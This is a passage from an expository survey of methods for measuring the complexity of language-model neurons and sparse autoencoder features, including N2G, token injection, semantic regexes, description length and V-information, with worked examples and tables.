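Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, combined several of these tests in an algorithm, N2G. They applied it to all 18,432 feed-forward neurons of a six-layer language model, whose design discourages polysemantic neurons. For each neuron, they took the 20 training passages with the highest activation, each 1,024 tokens long, and gave N2G ten of them. The algorithm has four steps:

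1. Pruning: start from the most active token and add preceding tokens until the activation reaches half its original value. The result is a minimal sufficient context with a threshold of 50%.
2. Importance: replace each remaining token with a padding token, a placeholder with no meaning, and calculate the relative change.
3. Substitution: have DistilBERT, a small language model that fills gaps in text, suggest replacements for each important context token. Keep the new versions that preserve more than half of the activation.
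4. Graph building: join the sequences into a graph that leads from each active token back through the context it needs. Unimportant tokens become wildcards, which match anything.

One resulting graph describes a neuron in layer 1 that is active on "except" after words such as "everyone".

Deleting "expected" shows that the expect-to detector depends on the word, but only replacing it, for example with "expects" and then "wanted", shows which other words would work. Replacing the active token would distinguish the colour detector, which still activates when "blue" replaces "red", from the advertisement detector. N2G replaces only the context, so it can find a category of active words only if several members appear in the ten passages.

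Foote and colleagues tested each graph on the ten passages that N2G had not seen. The graph had to predict where the neuron would fire, meaning where its activation would exceed half its maximum. Precision is the share of predicted firings that occurred, recall is the share of actual firings that the graph predicted, and F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They compared the graphs with two simple lists. One contained every token that had activated the neuron, regardless of context. The other matched a token only if the five tokens before it were also the same as when it had activated the neuron.

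| Layer | N2G precision | N2G recall | N2G F1 | F1 of token list | F1 of list with five preceding tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The graphs beat both lists in every layer, but they became much less accurate in later layers. Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to more complex neurons, which respond to abstract concepts in many different contexts. The shorter first version, *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), compares graphs from two layers. In a typical layer 0 graph, one of a few preceding tokens is often enough to activate the neuron, while the layer 3 graph requires a longer and more intricate context about software licensing.

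The token list provides clearer evidence about context than the graphs do. Its recall fell only from 0.89 in the first layer to 0.81 in the last, so ten passages still contained most of the tokens on which a later neuron fires. But its precision fell from 0.45 to 0.20, which means that a token that had activated a neuron was much less likely to activate it again in the last layer, as expected if later neurons depend more on the surrounding text.

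F1 is a poor complexity score because a mixture of simple patterns can also lower it. One neuron's graph had three disconnected parts, for a Dutch phrase, a Swedish phrase and variations on "a fun, over the top" in English. With only ten passages in total, N2G has few examples of each. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) applied N2G to features that represent whole steps of a model's reasoning. F1 dropped when a setting of the SAE forced several concepts into one feature.

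Foote and colleagues also measured context directly by recording how the activations of 100 neurons from each layer changed as they removed more and more of the preceding text. On average, neurons in later layers needed a much longer context. The average curves were smooth, but a single neuron's activation typically jumped once the text included an important token. For example, a neuron in layer 4 depended on the phrase "category: reptiles" and on the fragment "idae", which ends scientific names such as "Gekkonidae". The fragment could be at various distances, so the amount of context the neuron needed varied even though the necessary tokens stayed the same.

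### Short excerpts

SAE features can also stop activating when the surrounding text is shortened. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 activating examples per feature and cut each to the active token and the ten tokens on either side. Many features were no longer active on their own shortened examples. The study kept a feature only if at least 90% of its excerpts still activated it, and also dropped features too rare to supply 15 examples. Together, the two filters removed an average of 35% of features in smaller SAEs and between 51% and 79% in larger SAEs from Gemma Scope.

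These percentages include the rare features, which may be more common in large SAEs, so they don't estimate how many features need more than ten preceding tokens. Still, Tian and colleagues warn that their filtering may favour simpler features. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) raise the related possibility that automatically written descriptions hide how much a feature's activation depends on context.

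Another approach starts with almost no text and tests how much a feature responds to. *From Input to Output* inserts every token in the vocabulary into a very short template, such as "The" followed by the token. For 100 features of Gemma-2-2B, a language model used tokens found this way to describe what activates each feature. The score measured whether texts matching a description activated the feature and near misses did not. These descriptions scored 72.7%, compared with 82.1% for descriptions based on natural passages from Neuronpedia. Tokens with no real context therefore reveal much of what activates these features, but not all of it. Further revision narrowed the gap, raising the scores to 88.5% and 91.4%, but by then the method could also change the template and add context.

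### Injecting tokens into unrelated text

Deleting parts of a passage tests which ones a unit needs, and injecting a few tokens into text that lacks the rest of the supposed pattern tests whether those tokens are enough to activate it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used injection in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* to examine features that appeared to detect reasoning, which would be among the most abstract patterns anyone has claimed to find.

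Researchers often identify reasoning features by comparing activations on text with and without step-by-step reasoning. But reasoning text also contains characteristic words, such as "wait" and "let". A feature that detects "wait" would be much more active on the reasoning text, and its strongest examples might all contain reasoning. A rater who saw only those examples could reasonably give it a high complexity score. Inserting "wait" into a passage without reasoning distinguishes a reasoning feature from a "wait" feature, because only the "wait" feature should activate.

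Ma and colleagues took reasoning text from two datasets, one of difficult mathematics problems and one of general questions. They took other text from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and cut everything into pieces of at most 64 tokens. Their main experiments covered seven layers across three models, two from Google's Gemma 3 family and one from DeepSeek. They used both reasoning datasets with each layer, which made 14 configurations. In each configuration, they selected the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning and other text.

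For every feature, they found the tokens, pairs and triples with the highest average activation in the reasoning text. They then inserted a few of these into 500 passages from the Pile. There were eight ways of doing so, including placing three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage, replacing random words with them, and inserting two pairs or one triple. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between averages in standard deviations:

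d = (mean activation with injected tokens − mean activation without) / pooled standard deviation

The method with the largest effect determined each feature's class. The last two columns are calculated from Ma and colleagues' results for the 14 configurations.

| Class | Cohen's d | Range across configurations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | at least 0.8 | 23% to 66% | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6% to 16% | 12% |
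| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14% to 25% | 18% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 10% to 55% | 26% |

Between 45% and 90% of the features were token-driven to some degree. With 500 passages in each group, chance would seldom produce an effect of 0.2, even in the best of eight attempts. But an effect that small does not show that the tokens alone explain the feature. The share with a large effect, 23% to 66%, is a better estimate of how many features respond mainly to tokens or short phrases.

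The results also varied by model. In two older Gemma 2 models, as few as 43% of features were token-driven to any degree, and at most 8% had a large effect. A general claim about "reasoning features" would need to account for this difference.

Mean activations can make injected text look more similar to reasoning text than it is. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B with the mathematics data, the mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after injection and 558 on reasoning text. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the median after injection was still less than half the median on reasoning text. This combination of layer and dataset had the most context-dependent features of any configuration.

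The token-driven class could also include features that respond to any odd sequence at the start of a passage. The comparison was with unaltered text, and in that same configuration, placing tokens at the start was the most effective method for about 70% of features. Injecting random tokens in the same places would be a useful control.

### Token concentration and injection

Ma and colleagues also calculated token concentration, the share of a feature's activation that falls on its 30 strongest tokens. Depending on the configuration, between 30% and 78% of features had a concentration above one half. Like the injection results, this suggests that many supposed reasoning features depend on a limited vocabulary, but the two measures are not interchangeable. In one configuration, only 32% of features had high concentration, although 90% were token-driven to some degree. In another, 78% had high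 concentration and 64% were token-driven to some degree.

The measures can give conflicting results for the example detectors. The political-left detector has the highest possible concentration, but inserting "left" into a recipe would not activate it. A detector for hundreds of colour words could have low concentration, even though inserting any one of those words would activate it.

Injection does not measure abstraction either, since it would activate the colour detector as easily as the advertisement detector. A "token-driven" feature may also need more than one token. The expect-to detector would not activate if "to" were inserted alone but would activate for the pair "expected to", so its class would depend on the result for the pair. Publishing each feature's results separately for single tokens, pairs and triples would show which features need more than one token.

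If injecting a few tokens into unrelated text reliably activates a feature, the feature needs less of the pattern than its strongest examples suggested. If the tokens don't activate it, that is weaker evidence that the feature detects something as abstract as reasoning, because it may only need a longer phrase or a style of writing.

Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to examine what the context-dependent features respond to, covering up to 20 features per configuration. Gemini suggested what each feature detects, then wrote non-reasoning text that should activate it and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. Non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on the reasoning sample, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini classified none of the 248 features examined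 as a genuine reasoning feature.

One of these features responded to first-person accounts with words such as "first", "next" and "effectively". It was active on a description of stocking an office break room with coffee, but not on a plain solution to a subtraction problem about stickers. This is good evidence against calling it a reasoning feature. But its pattern appears to combine several conditions, so it is more complex than a detector for the word "first".

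The standard was also strict, since a feature that tracked reasoning imperfectly would probably have failed to meet it. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features selected by this kind of comparison, and note that a model could spread information about reasoning across many features.

They also suggest why SAEs might favour characteristic words. In their simplified model, reasoning text produces one constant cue, such as the word "wait", and variation spread over many directions. The SAE's penalty on total activation subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each component and sets anything smaller to zero. Suppose this amount is 0.5, the cue has a size of 3, and the variation has the same total size, spread evenly over 100 directions. Each direction then has a size of 0.3, because 100 × 0.3² = 3². The penalty reduces the cue to 2.5 and all the variation to zero. Real SAEs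 are more complicated, but a simple feature could plausibly come to stand in for a complex behaviour in this way.

### Problems with altered text

Deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical. If "She expected to win" becomes "She to win", the activation could change because "expected" is missing or because the grammar is broken. Replacing the word with a padding token keeps the other words in place, but the result may be just as unlike the model's training text. A natural substitute avoids this problem but can accidentally preserve the cue, as when "senate" replaces "parliament".

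Another option is to shuffle the words, which keeps every token but changes their order. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) tested units associated with particular languages this way. For many languages, a substantial fraction of the units were the same after shuffling, which suggests that these units depend little on word order. Shuffling would usually stop the expect-to detector from activating, but the political-left detector might stay active as long as the political words came before "left".

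Deleting or truncating text also changes the positions of the remaining tokens. If a position-dependent neuron, like those in OPT, were active only after the 200th token, it would be inactive on any shorter excerpt and appear to need about 200 tokens of context, whatever those tokens were. Replacing the earlier text with unrelated text of the same length would reveal the mistake.

Deleting one word at a time can miss a dependence when the evidence is redundant. Suppose a passage mentions both "Parliament" and "ministers" before "left", and the political-left detector has an activation of 10. Deleting "Parliament" might reduce it to 9.5 and deleting "ministers" to 9.4, so neither word would seem to matter. Deleting both might reduce it to 0.5. Testing every pair would reveal this, but a passage with 100 preceding tokens has 4,950 pairs. Minimal sufficient context is less vulnerable to this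 problem because it extends back until it includes enough evidence, but it doesn't show whether more distant evidence would also have been enough.

Some changes in activation have no clear cause. Tian and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write new texts similar to each feature's examples. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts. Human judges separately reviewed texts that had failed to activate highly interpretable features and rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the original examples. If a feature stops activating when a word is replaced, it may therefore be unreliable rather than dependent on that word.

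The choice of threshold also affects the result. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 on the full text, 5.5 on its token alone and 7 with one preceding token, and does not exceed 9 until there are 20 preceding tokens. Its minimal sufficient context is one token at N2G's threshold of 50%, two at 70% and 21 at 90%. Publishing the whole curve, as Foote and colleagues did for their layer averages, avoids having to choose a threshold.

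Even an accurate measure of context can mislead about complexity. Foote and colleagues found a neuron that responds to many unrelated tokens, but only in a repeated sequence such as "ab…ab". If the first "ab" is 500 tokens back, the neuron needs more than 500 tokens of context, and the variety of tokens also gives it a high count. But a short program could detect the repetition without knowing what the words mean. The political-left detector may need only one nearby word, yet it has to distinguish political text from every other kind.

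## How long a description the pattern needs

Another way to measure a pattern is by the length of its shortest accurate description. One sentence is enough to describe the "ab…ab" neuron, however much context the neuron needs. Description length doesn't correspond to any one of the five meanings of "complex". Extra conditions, exceptions and unrelated alternatives usually make a description longer. Abstraction can make it shorter if the language has a word for the category.

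### The shortest program

Computer science has an exact version of this idea called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. A million repetitions of "ab" have very low complexity because a short loop can print them, but the shortest program for a million random letters is about as long as the letters themselves. For a unit, the equivalent would be the shortest program that takes any input and outputs the unit's activation.

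No general method can find this length. To prove that a program is the shortest, one must rule out every shorter program. A shorter program that is still running might still print the pattern, and no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever finish. A researcher can only find a program that works, which sets an upper limit. The part of the network that computes a unit's activation is always such a program, but with millions of weights it is far too long to be a useful limit. Reproducing every weak activation exactly might require most of those weights, so a practical measure has to use a description that predicts the activations approximately.

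The length also depends on the programming language. Switching from one general-purpose language to another adds at most the length of a translator, because programs written in the old language can all run in the new one with the same translator. The translator's length hardly matters for a text of a billion letters, but it could be thousands of times the length of a simple pattern's description, so the choice of language can decide which of two units counts as more complex.

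### Semantic regexes

Boggust and colleagues designed a language of "semantic regexes" for describing features. Ordinary regular expressions, or regexes, are short formulas that programmers use to search text for strings of characters. A semantic regex can also match meanings. The group surveyed thousands of features on Neuronpedia by hand and added an element to the language when a recurring pattern required one. They stopped when the language could describe every feature they had examined.

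The language has three basic elements, one for each level of abstraction: symbols (exact strings), lexemes (the forms of a word) and fields (categories). For example, `[:symbol Advertisement:]` matches only that word. Four other elements restrict or combine these.

| Element | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | limits a match to one kind of text | a colour in political text, which matches "Green Party" but not "green apple" |
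| Sequence | requires one element directly after another | a time followed by "p.m." |
| Alternation | accepts any of several elements | "and" or "or" between two colours, as in "black and white" |
| Optional element | allows an element to be absent | "a", an optional colour and a flower, as in "a red rose" or "a daisy" |

GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that Boggust and colleagues call the explainer, writes the descriptions. Its prompt contains a brief definition of the language, a few worked examples, and the feature's ten top-activating examples with the active tokens marked. The model replies with a short explanation followed by a semantic regex. The researchers then measure complexity by the number of components in the expression (symbols, lexemes, fields and contexts) and by its level of abstraction, which rises as fields replace symbols and lexemes.

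The table below gives the number of components for each of the five example detectors. The last column gives the number in a more limited language that has only symbols, sequence and alternation.

| Invented detector | Semantic regex in words | Components | Components with symbols only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement detector | the symbol "Advertisement" | 1 | 1 |
| Expect-to detector | the lexeme "expect", then the symbol "to" | 2 | 5 |
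| Colour detector | the field "colour" | 1 | 4 |
| Political-left detector | the symbol "left" in the context "politics" | 2 | no short expression |
| Mixed detector | the symbol "by", "(" or "then" | 3 | 3 |

For the first four detectors, the semantic regex count roughly matches the number of conditions. The mixed detector has the highest count because each unrelated alternative adds a component. Without lexemes and fields, however, the expect-to and colour detectors both rank above it. The units are the same, but the second language has no short way to refer to the forms of a verb or to a category of words.

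Semantic regexes can describe some categories with very few components, because the label inside a field or context is free text. A feature for feelings of togetherness could be described as `[:field feelings of togetherness:]`, which has one component, the same number as the description for "Advertisement". Anthropic's rubric puts these two patterns at opposite ends of its scale. The component count is therefore of little use for judging abstraction, and it has to be read together with the rubric score. Counting characters instead would bring back the problem with word length. `[:symbol Advertisement:]` has 24 characters and `[:field color:]` has 15, although the second is more abstract.

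The language has no way to express a few of the patterns. It has no element that refers back to earlier text, so the explainer could describe the "ab…ab" neuron only by inventing a label such as "repeated sequences". The OPT neurons that respond to a token's position would also need an invented label. If these neurons got a count of 1, it would be because a label can contain anything.

### The rise across layers

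Boggust and colleagues generated semantic regexes for 1,000 features in each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. For each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, they described 1,000 features from each of two sets of SAEs, one with about 16,000 features per layer and the other with about 65,000. This produced 64,000 descriptions, which would be impractical to write by hand.

The average number of components per description increased from earlier to later layers. Descriptions with a single primitive (one symbol, lexeme or field) became less common, while combinations, particularly sequences and alternations, became more common. Lexemes also became less frequent and fields more frequent, so later descriptions were more abstract as well as longer. The group concluded that features become more complex deeper in the model.

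Including two sizes of Gemma SAE is useful because a larger SAE can split one feature into several. If it divided the colour detector into separate detectors for "red", "blue", "green" and "yellow", each would need only a symbol. The average level of abstraction would fall even though the language model had stayed the same.

Description length can help with this problem too. Stating which feature is active takes 12 bits if the SAE has 4,096 features and 16 bits if it has 65,536. A larger SAE may need fewer active features per token, but each one takes more bits to name. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) reports that judging SAEs by description length instead of sparsity, the number of active features, helped to avoid unwanted splitting and gave a principled way to choose an SAE's size. However, that length is for the layer's activations as a whole, not for the pattern that any single feature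 detects.

Alternation is the weakest part of the evidence for rising complexity. Boggust and colleagues describe one real feature as a field for clothing or a field for "Ernest". This expression has two components, as the expect-to detector's does, but they are unrelated patterns. If polysemantic features are more common in later layers, they could raise the average component count even if no individual pattern became more complex. But alternation can also be part of a single pattern. For example, one feature in the study responds to "and" or "or" in political text, and it would not be considered polysemantic.

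A better summary would count the alternatives separately from the conditions within each one. The mixed detector would then have three alternatives with one condition each, and the political-left detector would have one alternative with two conditions. Counting only the conditions in the longest alternative would give the five example detectors scores of 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1, which is closer to how complex their patterns are. Boggust and colleagues could apply this rule to the descriptions they already have.

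In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) treat complexity and polysemanticity as separate properties and analyse how each changes across a model's layers. They found that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and to overlook polysemanticity. They build their own explanations from structured components and revise them over several rounds with a tree-based method. This format is well suited to separating a feature with three simple patterns from a feature with one complicated pattern, a distinction that free text often blurs.

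Identifying the polysemantic features first would also help, but the usual automated scores may not be good at this. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives conditions that any measure of polysemanticity should satisfy and tests several candidates on Gemma and GPT-2 SAEs. A compute-intensive score based on a language model's explanations did worse than much simpler measures. This is not so surprising, because an explanation can be very accurate even if it just lists alternatives. "By", "(" or "then", for example, predicts the mixed detector perfectly.

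*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* found single-token features in the same set of GPT-2 Small SAEs without using descriptions, which provides a partial check on the trend. These features are concentrated in the first layer, which agrees with the rise in component counts. The support is weak, though, because they make up only about 1.3% of that layer's features, so moving them all elsewhere would barely change the layer's average.

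### Several descriptions of one feature

A feature's complexity score should not depend on which of its examples the explainer is given. Boggust and colleagues tested how much the descriptions vary with the examples. They took five features from each layer of GPT-2 Small and generated five descriptions of each feature, using a different random sample of its activating text each time. They compared semantic regexes with two common methods that produce ordinary English.

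| Method | Identical descriptions | Median length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic regexes | 33.6% | 41 |
| English, from five examples with activation values | 12.2% | 55 |
| English, from 20 examples with active tokens marked | 0.0% | 139 |

The lengths come from a larger sample of 100 features per layer across all three sets of SAEs.

The length of an ordinary English description is a poor measure of a pattern's complexity. The two English methods used the same language model to describe the same features, but one method's descriptions were about two and a half times as long as the other's. Much of the extra text was padding. For example, one description of a feature for the token "54" added that the number was "frequently associated with events". English descriptions can also leave out the most important word. Among features that *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally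 Necessary?* classed as single-token, only 64% had a Neuronpedia explanation that contained the token itself.

Semantic regexes were more consistent, but a third is still a low rate of agreement. Some of the variation comes from the language, since several expressions can describe the same feature and may have different numbers of components. For example, "German" has one component, while "German" in the context of Germany has two, although the context adds almost nothing. The language also doesn't specify whether a symbol matches capital letters, so the explainer sometimes writes only "fruit" and sometimes "fruit" or "Fruit". The explainer also makes mistakes in the language, which it has learned from a short prompt.

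The component counts are probably more stable than the descriptions. A field for "colours" and a field for "colour words" are not identical, but both have one component. For a complexity measure, how often the count stays the same and how much it typically changes when it doesn't would be more informative than the 33.6%.

This random variation has little effect on an average over 1,000 features, because high and low counts mostly cancel out. But it makes a single feature's score less reliable. A feature with a count of 3 might have received a 2 with a different ten examples, so ranking individual features would require several descriptions of each.

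Errors that go in the same direction don't cancel. If the explainer lists capitalised variants mainly for word-level features, and these are mostly in early layers, the early counts would be too high and the rise across layers would look smaller than it is. If it adds unnecessary contexts mainly to features in later layers, the rise would look larger than it is. Rewriting every expression in a standard form before counting, by merging capitalised variants and removing redundant contexts, would reduce both errors.

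### Short descriptions that are also accurate

The field "words" has only one component and matches every word in the language. It would be the shortest description of almost any unit if nothing penalised its mistakes. A standard solution is the principle of minimum description length, which adds the cost of correcting them:

total length = length of the description + length of the corrections

The colour detector shows how the two terms trade off. It does not activate on "purple" or "orange", so the field "colour" matches too much. A list of its four words is longer but has no errors. Suppose each component takes 10 bits, and correcting the field takes one bit for every colour word in the sample, to record whether the unit was active there.

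| Colour words in the sample | Total for the field "colour" | Total for the list of four words |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 + 20 = 30 bits | 40 bits |
| 100 | 10 + 100 = 110 bits | 40 bits |

The field is the better description when there is little text, but with more text the exceptions add so much length that the list becomes better, which raises the number of components from one to four. Component counts include only the first term of the formula, so the detector's score of 1 in the earlier table leaves out the length added by its mistakes. The top ten examples contain only colours that activate the unit, so they gave the explainer no evidence of those mistakes.

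Instead of adding corrections to the length, Boggust and colleagues test the accuracy of the descriptions separately. Two of their six tests show what can go wrong. In detection, a second copy of GPT-4o-mini reads passages and judges which ones match the description. Some of the passages activate the feature and others are random. In clarity, it writes new passages from the description, and the researchers run the network on them to see whether the feature becomes active. If P is the probability that a new passage activates the feature more strongly than a random one, with ties counted as half, then

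clarity = 2P − 1

If the explainer described the political-left detector as the symbol "left", without the political context, detection would hardly suffer, because random passages seldom contain the word. But if half of the newly written passages used "left" as a direction, P would be 0.5 + 0.25, or 0.75, and clarity would drop from 1 to 0.5. Too broad a description lowers clarity, and too narrow a one lowers detection, so a description's length is not a very useful measure of the pattern's complexity unless the description does well on both.

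Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as English descriptions, based on tests of 100 features per layer that allowed for a loss of up to 5%. The result was statistically significant for clarity in all three sets of features, but for detection only in GPT-2 Small. On several tests, semantic regexes also beat the English method that uses five examples. Overall, the restricted language seems to lose little accuracy. However, matching English is a modest standard if Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi are right that existing explanations tend to be too broad.

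A study with 24 AI experts shows how a missing condition can affect the count. For each feature description they read, participants wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. For 9 of the 12 features, participants separated the two kinds of phrase at least as well with the semantic regex as with the English description. One exception was a feature for days of the week in full sentences. Its semantic regex was a field for days of the week, so many people wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The English description included specific events and led people to write longer phrases, which worked better. The count of 1 for this feature was too low because the semantic regex left out part of the pattern.

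The field "musician" had a similar fault. The feature it described was active on the names of famous musicians, such as Taylor Swift, but the label would lead a reader to expect it to be active on the word "guitarist" too. A more exact description would need a longer label or another component, and only adding a component would change the count.

Better negative examples would expose more of these omissions. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi test explanations by searching for sentences that closely resemble a feature's activating text but don't activate it. For the political-left detector, one such sentence might be "three ministers left the party". It is political and contains the word, so a description must specify the right sense of "left" to exclude it. In *SAGE* (2025), a language model proposes several explanations for each feature, designs experiments to test them, and revises them based on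 the activations it observes. Its explanations predicted activations significantly better than those of earlier methods. Either approach could lengthen a description that was short only because nobody had looked for exceptions.

Accuracy should also be reported for each layer, since it may change with depth. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tested its English explanations at five depths in Gemma-2-9B. Scores for identifying what triggers a feature were highest 30% of the way through the model, dipped halfway through, and recovered to above 80% in the later layers. If the accuracy of semantic regexes varied in the same way, average counts from the middle layers would be the least reliable, but comparing early and late layers would be reasonably fair.

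A feature can have a short, accurate description without being important, as Heap and colleagues' tests of random models already suggested. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found something similar for SAEs that were themselves partly random, which scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, close to the 0.90 of fully trained ones.

### Compressing an image

Description length seems easier to measure for image files, because compression programs already shorten them. Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, used compression to study neurons in the visual system of two macaque monkeys. They recorded from three stages of visual processing, ordered here from early to late: the border of areas V1 and V2, area V4, and the inferotemporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects.

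For each recording site, they evolved an image that excited the neurons there:

1. A neural network that generates images, the generator, turned 30 random lists of numbers into 30 images.
2. The monkey viewed the images while the researchers recorded how strongly the neurons responded.
3. A search algorithm used the responses to choose new lists that were likely to produce a stronger response.
4. The generator turned these lists into new images, and the cycle repeated.

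The group called the final images prototypes. Prototypes for the early sites often showed black and white contours, while those for the inferotemporal cortex often resembled parts of faces, bodies or fruit.

To measure a prototype's complexity, Rose and colleagues rewrote it as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies, the method behind JPEG files. They then found the fewest waves that could still reconstruct the image:

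complexity ratio = fewest waves needed / total number of waves

A plain image needs few waves and has a ratio near 0. The group also applied the method to photographs, to simple shapes that researchers often show to monkeys, and to images evolved for 218 units of AlexNet, an early network for classifying photographs. As a control, they shuffled the numbers used to generate each monkey prototype and made a new image from the shuffled numbers.

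| Images | Median complexity ratio |
|---|---|
| Gabor patches (small blurred stripes) | 0.001 |
| Gratings and line shapes | 0.010 |
| Curved shapes | 0.033 |
| Prototypes for monkey neurons | 0.161 and 0.162 |
| Prototypes for AlexNet units | 0.209 |
| Shuffled controls | 0.224 and 0.226 |
| Photographs | 0.489 |

Where two values appear, each comes from a different monkey. The prototypes were far more complex than the usual test shapes but much simpler than photographs. Rose and colleagues suggest that the neurons represent something like an object or part of an object, with less detail than a whole scene.

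They also counted the parts in each image, using an algorithm that groups similar neighbouring pixels. The median prototype had about 52 parts for one monkey and 51 for the other, compared with 60 and 63 for the control images and between 13 and 20 for the simple shapes. The two measures put the three kinds of image in the same order, but because both measure properties of the same pictures, their agreement is better evidence about the pictures than about the neurons.

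Rose and colleagues made a second set of controls by evolving images towards a random target, with no neurons involved, and these had ratios of 0.196 and 0.204. AlexNet's ratio of 0.209 lies between the two kinds of control. Much of that ratio could therefore reflect the images this generator tends to produce, so it is weak evidence that AlexNet's units detect more complex patterns than the monkeys' neurons do.

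The complexity ratio also did not differ systematically between the three stages, probably because Rose and colleagues had not resized each image to fit the part of the visual field that the site responds to, and because most recordings combined several neurons. But the number of cycles did differ. Images for the early sites took a median of 10.5 cycles in one monkey and 12 in the other to reach half of their maximum response, compared with 17.5 and 16.4 for the inferotemporal cortex. Prototypes for AlexNet also took longer in each successive layer. Rose and colleagues attribute this to neurons becoming more specific, which compressing the final image apparently did not capture.

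Even a perfect compression program would measure only the complexity of an image, while a unit's pattern is the rule that decides which images activate it. The shortest description of the rule can differ greatly in length from that of an image that satisfies it. "All strings of 1,000 digits" is a very short rule, but most of the strings that satisfy it cannot be compressed. Likewise, a unit that responds to any fine, irregular texture would have a simple rule and a preferred image that is hard to compress. Conversely, suppose a unit responds to an arbitrary 50 out of 100 shades of grey, each shown as a plain square. Every image that activates it is very simple, but the rule has to list the 50 shades.

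A single image is also compatible with many rules. A prototype with a round pink outline and two dark spots might belong to a unit that detects faces, one that detects pink circles or one that detects pairs of dark spots, and its complexity ratio would be the same in each case. Removing the spots, changing the colour or replacing the drawing with a photograph of a face would help to distinguish these possibilities.

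## How much processing the pattern takes to extract

A pattern with a short description can still be hard to detect. "Whiskers" is a one-word description, but finding whiskers in a photograph requires picking out thin, curved lines against fur of nearly the same colour. The fifth meaning of "complex" is how much processing a pattern takes to extract. A pattern is simple in this sense if a weak predictor, such as a weighted sum of activations, can recover it from a network's early layers, and complex if the predictor can recover it only from late layers.

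### Information that a weak predictor can use

Mutual information is the standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. It assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power, which could break encryption. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed an alternative called V-information, where V is the set of predictors the researcher allows.

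Suppose the goal is to predict a feature's activation z from an input x. A predictor assigns a probability to each possible value of z, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual value. Let H_V(z) be the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve without x, and H_V(z | x) the lowest it can achieve with x. The V-information is the difference:

I_V(x → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | x)

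If V, the set of allowed predictors, contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. With a smaller V, processing the input, such as by decrypting it, can increase V-information. V-information can also be large in one direction and tiny in the other. For example, it is easy to compute the product of two large primes, but no known method quickly recovers the primes from the product.

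Fel and colleagues allow only linear predictors, which take a weighted sum of a layer's activations and treat the result as the centre of a bell curve with a variance of ½. The negative logarithm of that curve is the squared error plus a constant. The lowest loss without x is therefore the variance of z, and the lowest loss with x is the mean squared error of the best linear fit, with the same constant added to both. Subtracting one from the other gives

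I_V(x → z) = Var(z) × R²

where R² is the share of the variance that the fit explains.

### A score across layers

To get a complexity score, Fel and colleagues calculate the V-information from every layer to the feature and subtract the average from 1. If f₁(x) is the list of activations at the first layer, f₂(x) at the second, and so on up to layer n, then

K = 1 − [I_V(f₁(x) → z) + I_V(f₂(x) → z) + … + I_V(fₙ(x) → z)] / n

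A K near 0 means the feature is simple, and a K near 1 means it is complex. (Two sentences in the paper's main text reverse this scale, but the appendix and the results use it as described here.) When the feature has a variance of 1, K is 1 minus the average R². The values below are for two invented features in a network with five layers.

| Invented feature | R², layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Average | K |
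|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sky | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Whiskers | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The scores depend on which layers the researcher includes. With only layers 3 to 5, K would be 0.03 for the sky and 0.52 for whiskers. The order stays the same, but a K of 0.5 means different things in different networks.

The choice of predictors matters even more, because the network's later layers compute the whisker feature exactly from the activations at layer 1. If V included predictors as powerful as those layers, R² would be 1 everywhere and every feature would have a K of 0. Restricting V to linear predictors avoids this, but assumes each layer represents the feature in the form best suited to a linear predictor. If layer 3 holds the whisker information in a non-linear form that layer 4 can use, K will overestimate the feature's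 complexity.

The variance of z also affects K. A feature with a variance of 0.4 would have a K of 0.6 even if it could be decoded perfectly from every layer. Rescaling every feature to the same variance would remove this effect. Fel and colleagues note that K has no strict bounds, though their scores fell between 0 and 1.

### Simple and complex features in ResNet50

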